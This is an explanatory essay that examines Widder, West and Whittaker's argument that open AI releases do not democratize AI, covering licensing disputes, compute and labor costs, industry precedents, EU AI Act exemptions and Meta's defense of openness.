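# Widder, West and Whittaker's argument that open AI does not democratize AI

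## The two papers and what they mean by "open" AI

A modern AI system such as a chatbot runs on a model, which consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model outputs. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others let anyone download the weights, and a few also publish the training code and data. Supporters of open release often argue that it democratizes AI by giving startups, universities and independent programmers the technology too, so that a handful of large companies no longer control it.

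Three researchers dispute that argument. David Gray Widder worked at Carnegie Mellon University and then at Cornell Tech. Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. Sarah Myers West works at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argued that even the most open AI systems do not, on their own, give the public democratic access to AI or make its market competitive (the insufficiency claim). They also made the stronger argument that large companies can use openness to increase their own power, and that some already do (the entrenchment claim). A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second.

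### From preprint to journal article

In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and some companies and nonprofits wanted the law to exempt open source AI. Widder and colleagues noticed that the most strident calls for an exemption came from many of the same companies that advocates say open AI would challenge. They write that this observation motivated the paper. It proves little by itself, since a company can want lighter rules for many reasons, but it led them to ask what open AI lets people do in practice and who gains when lawmakers overestimate it.

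The preprint, dated August 16, 2023, is 27 pages long. One section presents OpenAI as a case of "openness as marketing". OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its staff to publish their work. In February 2019 it withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous, then published it that November, after researchers at Brown University had replicated the model and released their copy. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, the company declined to disclose the model's architecture, hardware or training data, partly to stay ahead of competitors. Another long section examines four claims from the policy debate: that open AI is safer because people can inspect it, that it is more dangerous because anyone can misuse it, that it reduces concentration in the industry, and that it drives innovation. For each claim, the authors ask who makes it and whether the available systems can support it.

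*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) appeared in *Nature* on November 28, 2024, in volume 635, pages 827 to 833. It is much shorter than the earlier paper. It mainly inventories what an AI system consists of and what openness can and cannot provide, and it calls for antitrust enforcement and data privacy protections. Despite the title, Widder, Whittaker and West accept that some AI systems are open in a meaningful sense. They argue that access to the resources for building such systems and running them at scale remains closed.

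In the preprint, Widder and colleagues say they take no position on whether openness in AI is good or bad in general, and they credit it with making valuable research and some kinds of accountability possible. They end with a harsher warning that relying on open source AI in isolation "could make things far worse". They are criticizing reliance on openness alone, though a hurried reader could take the warning for an attack on open release.

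### What a developer can open

A developer makes a large model in several steps and can publish or withhold what each one produces. The developer first collects and cleans a lot of data, then runs training code over it on many specialized chips. The result is a base model, a large model trained from scratch that others can build on. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task, at a small fraction of the original cost. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers, which costs money every time a user asks a question. Compute means the chips and data centers needed for training and inference. Programmers usually write the code with a development framework, a shared library such as PyTorch.

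The term "open source" comes from ordinary software, where it refers to software under a license that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 1998, maintains the standard definition. The definition works well for ordinary software because the source code gives a programmer what she needs to change the program. An AI model has no single equivalent of source code. Its behavior depends on the data, the training code and the weights together, and people disagree about which of these a developer must release for the model to count as open source.

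Widder and colleagues therefore mostly avoid the term "open source". They write "open" AI, in quotation marks, for any system with at least one component that outsiders can inspect, reuse or extend. They deliberately include what they call "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest claims", because those claims also shape what lawmakers believe. Critics use the term openwashing for such claims, in which a company calls a system open although its license or missing components rule out what the word implies. Because the category is so broad, anyone can find fault with "open" AI by picking a system that is barely open. The argument is convincing only if it also holds for the maximally open systems, which come with weights, code, training data and documentation under a permissive license. Widder and colleagues recognize this and state their conclusion about those systems in particular.

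Two language models from the preprint show how widely the meaning of "open" varies. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and described it as open source. Anyone who gives Meta contact details and accepts the license, which Meta wrote itself, can download the weights, but Meta disclosed little about the training data. Under the license's best-known clause, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must request permission, which Meta may grant "in its sole discretion". A startup that passes 700 million users after the release date keeps its rights. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. Meta kept the 700-million threshold in the license for Llama 3.2. Llama 2's license also forbids using the model or its output to improve any other large language model.

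EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released GPT-Neo's weights under the MIT license, a standard license that permits nearly any use, along with detailed information about how it configured and trained the model. It also published the training data as the Pile, a collection it compiled from 22 smaller datasets, including Wikipedia and YouTube subtitles. A researcher can therefore check whether a certain document was in GPT-Neo's training data, but would have to guess for Llama 2. Both are open-weight models, meaning that people can download the weights, whatever the license says and whether or not the data is public. Of the two, only GPT-Neo comes close to maximal openness, as do EleutherAI's Pythia models.

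### The dispute over the term "open source"

The Open Source Initiative objected to Meta's wording within days. *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* cited points 5 and 6 of the initiative's definition, which bar licenses from discriminating against persons or groups and against fields of endeavor, respectively. The 700-million clause violates point 5. Meta's Acceptable Use Policy, which bars some uses related to critical infrastructure and controlled substances, violates point 6. The initiative objected to calling such a license open source, but did not dispute Meta's right to hold competitors off. It also defended the rule against restricting uses, arguing that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices and airplanes because its license left such choices to users.

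Meta kept using the label. In a second statement, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative found the same faults in the Llama 3 licenses and a new one, the exclusion of people in the European Union.

By then the initiative had a definition made for AI. It published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a consultation that began in 2022. Under Open Source Initiative rules, a system qualifies if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and if the developer supplies three things:

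- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The most contested part of the Open Source AI Definition is that developers need not release all the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the organization's reasons. Privacy law can forbid sharing medical records, for instance, and the right to train on copyrighted text often does not include the right to share it. The organization argues that requiring full release would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Opponents reply that nobody can fully reproduce or check a system without the data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024)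 welcomed the definition for its clear stance on what does not qualify but called the data requirements contentious.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models before its release. Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2 failed, as did models from Microsoft, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The Open Source Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications. T5 is the most relevant of these models to Widder and colleagues' argument, because it passed even though one of the world's largest technology companies made it. Whether a model meets the definition depends on what its developer releases and on what terms, regardless of who owns the data centers.

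Writers also disagree about whether openness is a matter of degree. Widder and colleagues follow Irene Solaiman in treating it as a gradient, and Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) also see a problem in sorting such complex systems into open and closed. Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the Open Source Initiative, held in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) that open source is a threshold a system either meets or doesn't. A law with exemptions for open source AI, such as the EU's AI Act, needs some such threshold, but the gradient is more useful for describing what a given release lets people do.

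Version 1.0 of the definition was still current in December 2026. On October 21 of that year, the Open Source Initiative held its first "salon", in Raleigh, North Carolina. The invitation, *Open Source AI Salon*, described the event's purpose as examining the definition's impact and shaping its practical application. The initiative plans more meetings on the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

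### Three things openness offers, and their limits

Widder and colleagues group the benefits of open AI into transparency, reusability and extensibility. They accept that all three are real but argue that each is limited.

Transparency is the ability to examine a system's code, documentation and data. Its first limit is technical. A programmer can often work out from source code what an ordinary program will do, but the code and documentation of a large model do not reveal how it will behave in a given setting. The second limit is that examining code takes money and attention, which Widder, West and Whittaker illustrate with OpenSSL, an encryption library. Anyone could read its code, and about two-thirds of the world's websites relied on it. In 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could let attackers extract passwords and other private information. The project had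 been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, and Widder, West and Whittaker attribute the late discovery partly to the lack of resources for auditing the code. Afterwards Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others set up a fund and each gave it $300,000.

Heartbleed is good evidence that software can be open to audit without anyone auditing it, even when much of online commerce depends on it. It does not show that closed code fares better, and Widder, West and Whittaker do not say so. They agree that open systems can be safer because outsiders can test them, and they ask advocates to explain who will do the testing, who will pay, and who is responsible when a known flaw goes unfixed.

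Reusability means third parties have both the material and the legal permission to use it again. Llama 2's license shows one way that permission can be limited. Widder, West and Whittaker put more emphasis on a practical limit that no license can remove. Downloading the weights may be free, but serving a large model to many users takes compute, which most organizations have to rent.

Extensibility is the ability to build on a finished model, usually by fine-tuning. A hospital could adapt an open-weight model to medical notes without paying for the original training. But fine-tuning would not let it revisit the choices that went into the base model, such as which data to include and what to filter out. Widder, West and Whittaker call these "editorial" decisions and argue that they stay with whoever could afford to train the model from scratch. They describe fine-tuned products as mostly "barnacles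 on the hull of Big Tech".

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in order, the reasoning of the two papers runs as follows.

1. Open release shares artifacts: weights, code and sometimes data and documentation.
2. Building a large model from scratch, or running one for a large public, takes resources that the artifacts do not supply, above all compute, prepared data and human labor.
3. A few large technology companies hold most of those resources.
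4. Therefore openness alone does not democratize AI or make its market competitive. (The insufficiency claim.)
5. The same companies profit from openness, for example through outsiders' unpaid improvements to their models and through development frameworks that fit their own products.
6. Therefore companies can and do use openness to increase their own power. (The entrenchment claim.)

The insufficiency claim depends heavily on what "democratize" means. Widder and colleagues mean access to the whole process, from the first choice of data to a service with millions of users. Someone who means only that more people can use, study and adapt good models can accept every premise and still say that openness democratizes AI. Widder and colleagues' standard is demanding, and they note in a preprint footnote that more than one of them doubts whether AI can ever be democratized. They call maximal openness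 *necessary* but not sufficient for a level playing field, so showing that openness helps does not refute them. A critic would have to show that openness is enough without any change in who holds the resources, or that outsiders can now get those resources easily. A critic who argued the latter would be disputing premises 2 and 3, which describe the industry at a certain time and could stop being true.

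The entrenchment claim needs different evidence because it is about cause and effect. Finding maximally open models in a market that a few companies still dominate is sufficient to show that openness is not enough. Showing that a company profits from openness does not establish entrenchment. Suppose a company releases a model and gets useful improvements from volunteers, but then loses half its customers to rivals who run the same weights more cheaply. It has gained something from openness but is weaker overall. The claim holds only if the company gains more than its competitors do and ends up with more power than it would have had by keeping the model closed. Executives' statements can show that a company expects such an advantage, but showing that it gets one requires evidence about market shares, prices and the choices available to its users.

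## Whether open models free their users from Big Tech's compute, data and labor

The insufficiency claim depends on premise 2, that building a large model or serving it to the public takes resources a download does not include, and premise 3, that a few companies hold most of those resources. The industry has changed a lot since 2023, and both premises apply more to some users than to others. Training a model from scratch, running a finished model for one company's staff and serving millions of people take very different amounts of compute. Widder and colleagues focus on building models and serving them to the public at scale. Their statement that compute is scarce and expensive "outside of privatized enterprise contexts and individual tinkering" allows that a firm may be able to run an open model for itself.

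### Chips and the software written for them

Developers train and run most large models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. In the *Nature* paper, Widder, West and Whittaker put Nvidia's share of the market for advanced AI chips at 70 to 90 percent. They add that more than four million developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. CUDA is proprietary and works only on Nvidia hardware, so a lab that changes supplier has to rewrite and retune code as well as buy new chips. OpenAI published an open source alternative, Triton, but in 2023 it also ran only on Nvidia's chips, so its users still had to buy from Nvidia.

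That lock-in has since loosened. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a very large language model. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, gave the same command for running K3 on eight Nvidia chips or eight chips from its rival AMD. Huawei announced support for K3 on its Ascend chips the same day, according to 张 (2026) in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*. Moonshot also reported on its Kimi site that an early version of K3 did most of the team's tuning of low-level chip code, and that the company had tested K3 at this task on a non-Nvidia chip too. If AI can do much of the work of rewriting code for other chips, CUDA's four million developers protect Nvidia less than they did in 2024.

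But a developer who leaves Nvidia may end up depending on another giant company. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, they had the computing power of two million Nvidia H100 chips, double the previous quarter's total. Spending at the frontier has also grown. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nvidia has more competition than when the two papers appeared, but very few organizations can spend this much.

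### Data that is free but not ready to use

Widder and colleagues argue that a developer cannot simply feed a free dataset to a model and expect good results, even though data looks like the easiest of the resources to share. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes a huge monthly collection of web pages, and EleutherAI's Pile is also free to download. BigScience, an international research project, trained its open model BLOOM on 498 datasets. It needed a complex process to decide how to govern the data, and people filtered out spam, code and other noise by hand. Meta mixed seven datasets in different proportions for the first LLaMA model. For its Falcon model, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates removed duplicates and low-quality pages from Common Crawl, then added research papers and social media conversations.

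A developer could publish its cleaned training data, and then nobody else would have to repeat the work. This makes data a weaker barrier than compute, because copying the data costs almost nothing. Training on it still takes chips, however, and new models need new data.

Widder and colleagues also ask who benefits when a community gives its data away. Their example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that works on language technology. It argues that many indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open source technology, so that by simply publishing their data "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". Te Hiku Media therefore uses its own Kaitiakitanga License, which treats the people the data comes from as its guardians. This objection follows from the unequal distribution of compute, because an open dataset is most valuable to whoever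 can afford to train on it, and that is rarely the community that recorded it.

Te Hiku Media has good reasons not to publish its data, which is in some tension with the view that a level playing field requires maximal openness, including published data. Widder and colleagues do not conclude that datasets should be closed. They say secrecy mostly makes the problem worse, because outsiders then cannot check whether a company has used material against its owners' terms.

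### The people who label data and rate answers

People do much of the work of building and running a model. They label data and moderate what the system produces once it is in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they also compare a model's answers, and developers use their choices to train it further. Widder and colleagues describe how OpenAI hired workers in Kenya through the outsourcing firm Sama to help filter harmful material. The workers had to read and view horrific content repeatedly, for low wages and without meaningful support. They later unionized and asked the Kenyan parliament to investigate. Contractors who worked on Google's Bard chatbot reportedly had little training and frantic deadlines.

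The pay is low, but the work takes so many people and hours that the total is expensive for a small developer. Most of what the public knows about this work comes from journalists and the workers themselves, since companies publish little. Widder and colleagues observe that people readily criticize a company for withholding weights or data, but hardly anyone criticizes this secrecy as a lack of openness. That is still largely true. The Open Source AI Definition of 2024 requires developers to describe their labeling procedures, but not who did the labeling, for what pay or in what conditions.

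Developers can save on both data and labor through distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. Those answers replace some of the work that people would otherwise do. Chinese companies have used this method to develop competitive models cheaply, but it makes them depend on other companies' products. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, which is partly why the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

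### Reaching customers

A company with a good model also needs buyers, and many businesses already buy their computing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Mistral, a French startup founded in 2023, became known for releasing strong models under a permissive license. In February 2024 it announced a multiyear partnership with Microsoft, which would supply compute and sell Mistral's models through its Azure cloud. Microsoft also made a small investment. On the same day, Mistral introduced Mistral Large, its most capable model at the time, and did not release its weights.

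Mistral had won attention with open models, and within a year of its founding it sought Microsoft's computing power and sales channel. This fits the claim that openness alone does not free companies from Big Tech. But Mistral also sold access through its own platform, so Azure was an attractive route to customers rather than the only one, and one startup's choice cannot show that others had no alternative.

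### What a small firm needs to run a large model

Suppose a law firm wants to run an open-weight model without sending client files to anyone else's service. To produce answers at a useful speed, its chips must hold the model's parameters (the learned numbers, mostly weights) in their own fast memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers can reduce it by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality.

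Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each. A common data center chip such as the H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a firm would need at least eleven to hold the model. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 405 GB and fit on a standard server with eight such chips. That leaves 235 GB for conversations in progress, which also take up memory.

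Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the successor to K3 whose weights the company published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many.

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | 80 GB chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 810 GB | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 405 GB | 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 | 5,600 GB | 70 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

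The actual files are somewhat larger than the last row suggests, because Moonshot stores some parameters more precisely. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the files of K3, a model of the same size, at 1,561 GB. K3 has a mixture-of-experts design. It is divided into 896 parts and uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so each token takes about as much calculation as it would in a model of 104 billion parameters. The design does not reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use any of the other parts.

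The eight Nvidia B300 chips that vLLM recommends for K3 have 288 GB each, or 2,304 GB in all, which leaves about 740 GB for conversations. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to a price index quoted by The Business Times, so eight cost about $58 an hour, or $41,000 for a month of continuous use. Hyperstack showed that K3 also runs on 32 of the older H100 chips, for $64 an hour. These are minimum setups, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that those would cost more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) to buy.

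Most small firms would do better to pay Moonshot per token than to rent chips and run K3 themselves. 快刀青衣 gives Moonshot's price for K3 as $15 per million output tokens, about a third of what comparable closed models cost. The hourly rent of eight B300s would buy 3.8 million output tokens, so a firm would have to generate more than 1,000 tokens every second, day and night, before renting became cheaper. Counting what Moonshot charges for input would lower that figure, but few small firms would come near it.

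The law firm still gains something from the open weights. If it wants privacy enough to pay for its own server, it can run the model there, which no customer of a fully closed model can do. If it prefers a service, it can choose among several companies that run the same model and switch between them later. 张 lists Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean among those that supported K3 from the first day. None of them is Amazon, Microsoft or Google, though the firm still depends on somebody else's chips.

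### Falling costs and smaller models

That dependence is quickly getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI study which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for OpenAI's o3 model to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline slows over time, from about 66 percent a quarter when a level of performance is first reached to 32 percent a quarter two years later.

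For a user with a fixed need, this is a serious objection to premise 2. If a model is good enough to sort a firm's invoices this year, one of the same quality will probably cost very little in two years, and nobody will need a Big Tech company's resources to pay for it. Small open models strengthen the objection because they can run without a data center. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

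The objection has less force for a company that must match the best systems available. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running frontier models rises between 3- and 18-fold a year, even as a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten closed developers less than it appears, because frontier companies' own models also keep getting cheaper at any given level. OpenAI made both o3 and the far cheaper model that undercut it, and released the weights of neither. Falling costs have made AI available to many more people, but they do not necessarily move customers away from the largest suppliers.

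### Models built outside Big Tech

Building a base model independently is harder, though some groups have managed it. BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that Hewlett Packard Enterprise built for the French government. Widder and colleagues acknowledge this but call it the "scant exception that proves the rule", because public projects usually rent computing power from large cloud companies. Another exception followed in September 2025, when the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on the center's own supercomputer, Alps, and published the weights, code and details of the training data under a permissive license.

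Apertus shows that a small country can build a maximally open model without renting from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Its supercomputer, Alps, still uses Nvidia chips, and the larger Apertus model has one-fortieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. The two public projects weaken premise 3, which concerns who holds the resources, more than they weaken the claim that openness is insufficient. Openness let others use the results, but the developers succeeded because governments had paid for supercomputers.

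Chinese companies pose a bigger challenge to the idea that a few American firms are in control. Moonshot and Z.AI train models near the frontier, and The Business Times reports that they do so at substantially lower cost than their American rivals. But they still want Nvidia chips, which US export controls restrict, and they have gained access to many of them by renting capacity in data centers outside China. Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

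On November 19, 2026, the United States moved to close the overseas route. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the aim is to prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions through remote computing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million points on an official measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centers count together. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

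The eight chips that can run K3 are far below that threshold, so the rule mainly affects training and large services. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. The rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until 2027. Z.AI has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times that size. Better engineering can evidently make up for some of the missing chips. The forecasts of delay come from anonymous sources, and the rule is too new for anyone to know how strictly the government will apply it.

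The Chinese labs show that companies other than the American technology giants can build strong models. They also show that a developer can publish all its weights and still depend on hardware that a foreign company designs and a foreign government controls.

### Serving the public

Widder and colleagues' argument is strongest for models that serve large numbers of users, because inference can end up using more compute than training. One rough estimate in the preprint is that ChatGPT uses more compute in a week than OpenAI needed to train GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that the company was so short of GPUs that "the less people use our products, the better".

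Open developers have run into the same problem. A Stanford team's Alpaca model could run on a single laptop, but the team took down its public chatbot because of the cost and the model's false statements. BigScience trained BLOOM on a public supercomputer, yet Widder and colleagues list the model as running on Amazon's cloud. On July 19, 2026, eight days before it released the weights of its K3 model, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of compute, according to a headline from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

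After K3's weights were released, other hosts could serve some of the demand that Moonshot could not meet. According to 快刀青衣, K3's license sets extra conditions for companies that offer the model as a service and exceed a certain revenue or number of users, but most commercial use is exempt. Customers could buy access to K3 from more companies, but each new host had to find its own chips.

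## How companies gain from open releases, and how Meta defends them

The cost of compute may explain why openness fails to spread power, but it doesn't explain why a company would spend billions of dollars on a model and then give away the weights. Widder and colleagues look for the reason in the history of ordinary software. They describe a "clear playbook" by which large companies own the ecosystem around an open project, benefit from volunteers' work and set the terms on which others take part. Their four main precedents differ in mechanism and in how much the company gained over its competitors, and the latter matters most for the entrenchment claim.

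### Linux, Android, MongoDB and PyTorch

IBM used an open project, Linux, to weaken its rival Microsoft. In the late 1990s Microsoft was pushing Windows from office computers onto the servers that businesses bought from IBM and others. Linux, a free operating system that Linus Torvalds had started as a student in 1991, could run those servers too. In December 2000 IBM announced that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. A customer who paid nothing for the operating system had more to spend on IBM's machines and consulting, and Microsoft lost a chance to sell Windows. Economists call two products complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. A company therefore gains when a complement to its product becomes cheaper, especially if a rival had been selling that complement.

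IBM never owned Linux. In 2000 it set up the Open Source Development Labs with Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and others, and in 2007 the Labs merged with the Free Standards Group to form the Linux Foundation. Google and Amazon could use Linux on the same terms as IBM, and they built their data centers on it. IBM profited from openness, but so did Google and Amazon, which grew much larger than IBM.

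Google kept more control over Android. It has published the core of this phone operating system under a permissive license since 2008, which spares manufacturers the cost of writing their own. But buyers also expect the Play Store and Google Maps, which are proprietary. In 2018 the European Commission found that Google required manufacturers who wanted the Play Store to install its search app and browser too, and to promise not to sell any phones with versions of Android it had not approved. The Commission also found that Google's terms had kept several large manufacturers from selling devices with one such version, Amazon's Fire OS. It fined Google €4.34 billion. An EU court upheld most of the decision in 2022 and reduced the fine slightly.

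The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Android's openness had helped competition among apps but not among operating systems. App developers could reach phones from many manufacturers at once, but anyone with a new operating system had to persuade those manufacturers to give up a free one that already had millions of apps. Android is the strongest of the four precedents for the entrenchment claim. But the open code alone would not have given Google its control, much of which came from contracts over Android's closed parts.

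In the third case, Amazon gained after another company, MongoDB, published its database's code under an open source license. Large cloud companies could sell such software as a service without paying its developer. MongoDB tried to prevent this in October 2018 with a new license that requires anyone selling the database as a service to publish the code of the whole service. Three months later, Amazon launched DocumentDB, a separate database that its engineers wrote to accept the same commands, so that programs written for MongoDB would work with it. The new license could not stop this because it covered only MongoDB's code, which Amazon had not copied.

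Amazon already had the data centers and customers, so it could profit from the demand that MongoDB had created. But MongoDB survived, and it sells its own cloud service. Its annual revenue grew from $267 million in the fiscal year when Amazon launched DocumentDB to about $2 billion six years later.

Meta's PyTorch is the precedent closest to AI, because most developers now build models with it. A programmer describes the structure of a model, and PyTorch calculates how each weight should change during training and runs the calculations on the available chips. Meta, then called Facebook, released PyTorch in early 2017, when Google's TensorFlow was the leading framework. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in April 2023 that the best developers across the industry were using the same tools as Meta's own engineers, so Meta could easily build those developers' innovations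 into its products.

Meta gave up formal ownership of PyTorch in September 2022, when it moved the framework to a new foundation inside the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the first governing board. Individual maintainers make the technical decisions and companies themselves have no vote, although many of the maintainers have worked at Meta. Because PyTorch is widely used, Meta gets improvements to it and recruits who already know its tools. Competitors such as OpenAI, which made PyTorch its standard framework in 2020, get the same benefits.

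### The LLaMA leak and the Google memo

Meta learned from a leak what outsiders would do with one of its language models. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA model, for noncommercial use only, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Within weeks programmers had LLaMA running on laptops, and many groups were fine-tuning it and sharing the results.

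That May the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google memo, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. Its writer, the engineer Luke Sernau, called Meta the one clear winner because the leak of its model had brought it "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Most volunteers were working on Meta's architecture, so the company could put their improvements into its products. Sernau said Google had gained in the same way from Chrome and Android, and he urged it to do so again. Widder and colleagues also use the phrase "free labor" in their preprint's abstract.

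Sernau's memo shows that an engineer at a rival company saw openness as a source of power for Meta. But he mainly argued that volunteers were improving open models too quickly for Google or OpenAI to stay ahead. If he was right, openness threatened two of the industry's strongest companies while helping a third. His forecast was at best premature, since closed models still led in December 2026. The memo is better evidence of Meta's expected gains than of harm to competition.

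### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

Companies can also use openness to argue for lighter regulation. As examples of such lobbying on the AI Act, Widder and colleagues cite remarks by the head of Microsoft-owned GitHub, a joint industry statement led by the software trade group BSA, and a submission from Google. They warn that regulation shaped by these companies' views could concentrate power further. Smaller organizations, including EleutherAI, Creative Commons and Open Future, also sought relief. In a July 2023 paper, they joined GitHub in asking for rules that open source developers could meet.

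The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two main exemptions for open releases. Article 2 exempts AI systems released under free and open source licenses, unless they are high-risk, banned by the Act, or covered by its rule that people must be told when they are dealing with AI. Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A developer need not prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires for regulators and for companies building on the model if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, under a license that permits use, modification and sharing. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

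The second exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

A model of that size is therefore nearly four times the threshold. The exemption stops "exactly where frontier models start", as Constantin (2026) put it in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

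Smaller models can also lose the exemption because of their licenses. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licenses that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial license for particular uses. Llama's license does not qualify because of its 700-million-user clause.

The large companies thus got much less than a blanket exemption, and the groups that benefit most publish modest models on permissive terms. This weakens the claim that lobbying for openness entrenched anyone in Europe, though it is little evidence of what the companies had hoped for. Meta was still dissatisfied, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

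### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Meta does not appear to have replied directly to either paper. Its public position comes mainly from Zuckerberg's letters and essays, none of which mentions Widder, West or Whittaker. His fullest defense of open models is *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024.

Zuckerberg begins the letter with Unix, an older operating system that several large companies sold in closed versions until Linux overtook them. He expects AI to develop the same way. He argues that developers want to train models on their own data, keep sensitive information off other companies' servers, and avoid a supplier that can change its prices or terms. He says Llama 3.1 405B costs roughly half as much to run as closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

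Zuckerberg is just as direct about what Meta gains. He complains that Apple's fees and rules for the iPhone have held back Meta's products, and he did not want to depend in the same way on a competitor's AI model. An open model could become the industry standard, and outsiders would then produce tools and chip optimizations that Meta could use. Meta would lose little advantage by giving away one model, since competitors would soon have something similar. Doing so also would not undercut Meta's income as it would OpenAI's, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

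Meta's approach comes close to what IBM did with Linux. Meta earns its money from advertising, and capable AI is a complement to its apps, so it benefits if nobody can charge much for AI. Zuckerberg largely agrees with Widder, West and Whittaker about Meta's motives, but they disagree about the effect on everyone else. He writes that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also expects them to be safer, because more people can examine them and because large institutions with more compute can hold small malicious users in check.

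A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded about open releases. In *Personal Superintelligence*, published on July 30, 2025, he still wanted to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible, but he expected AI systems more capable than people to raise new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

### From Llama to Muse

By then Meta was rebuilding its AI division. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta had postponed the largest version. In June Meta invested about $14 billion in the data-labeling company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta released the group's first model on April 8, 2026, announcing it in *Introducing Muse Spark*, but kept the weights closed.

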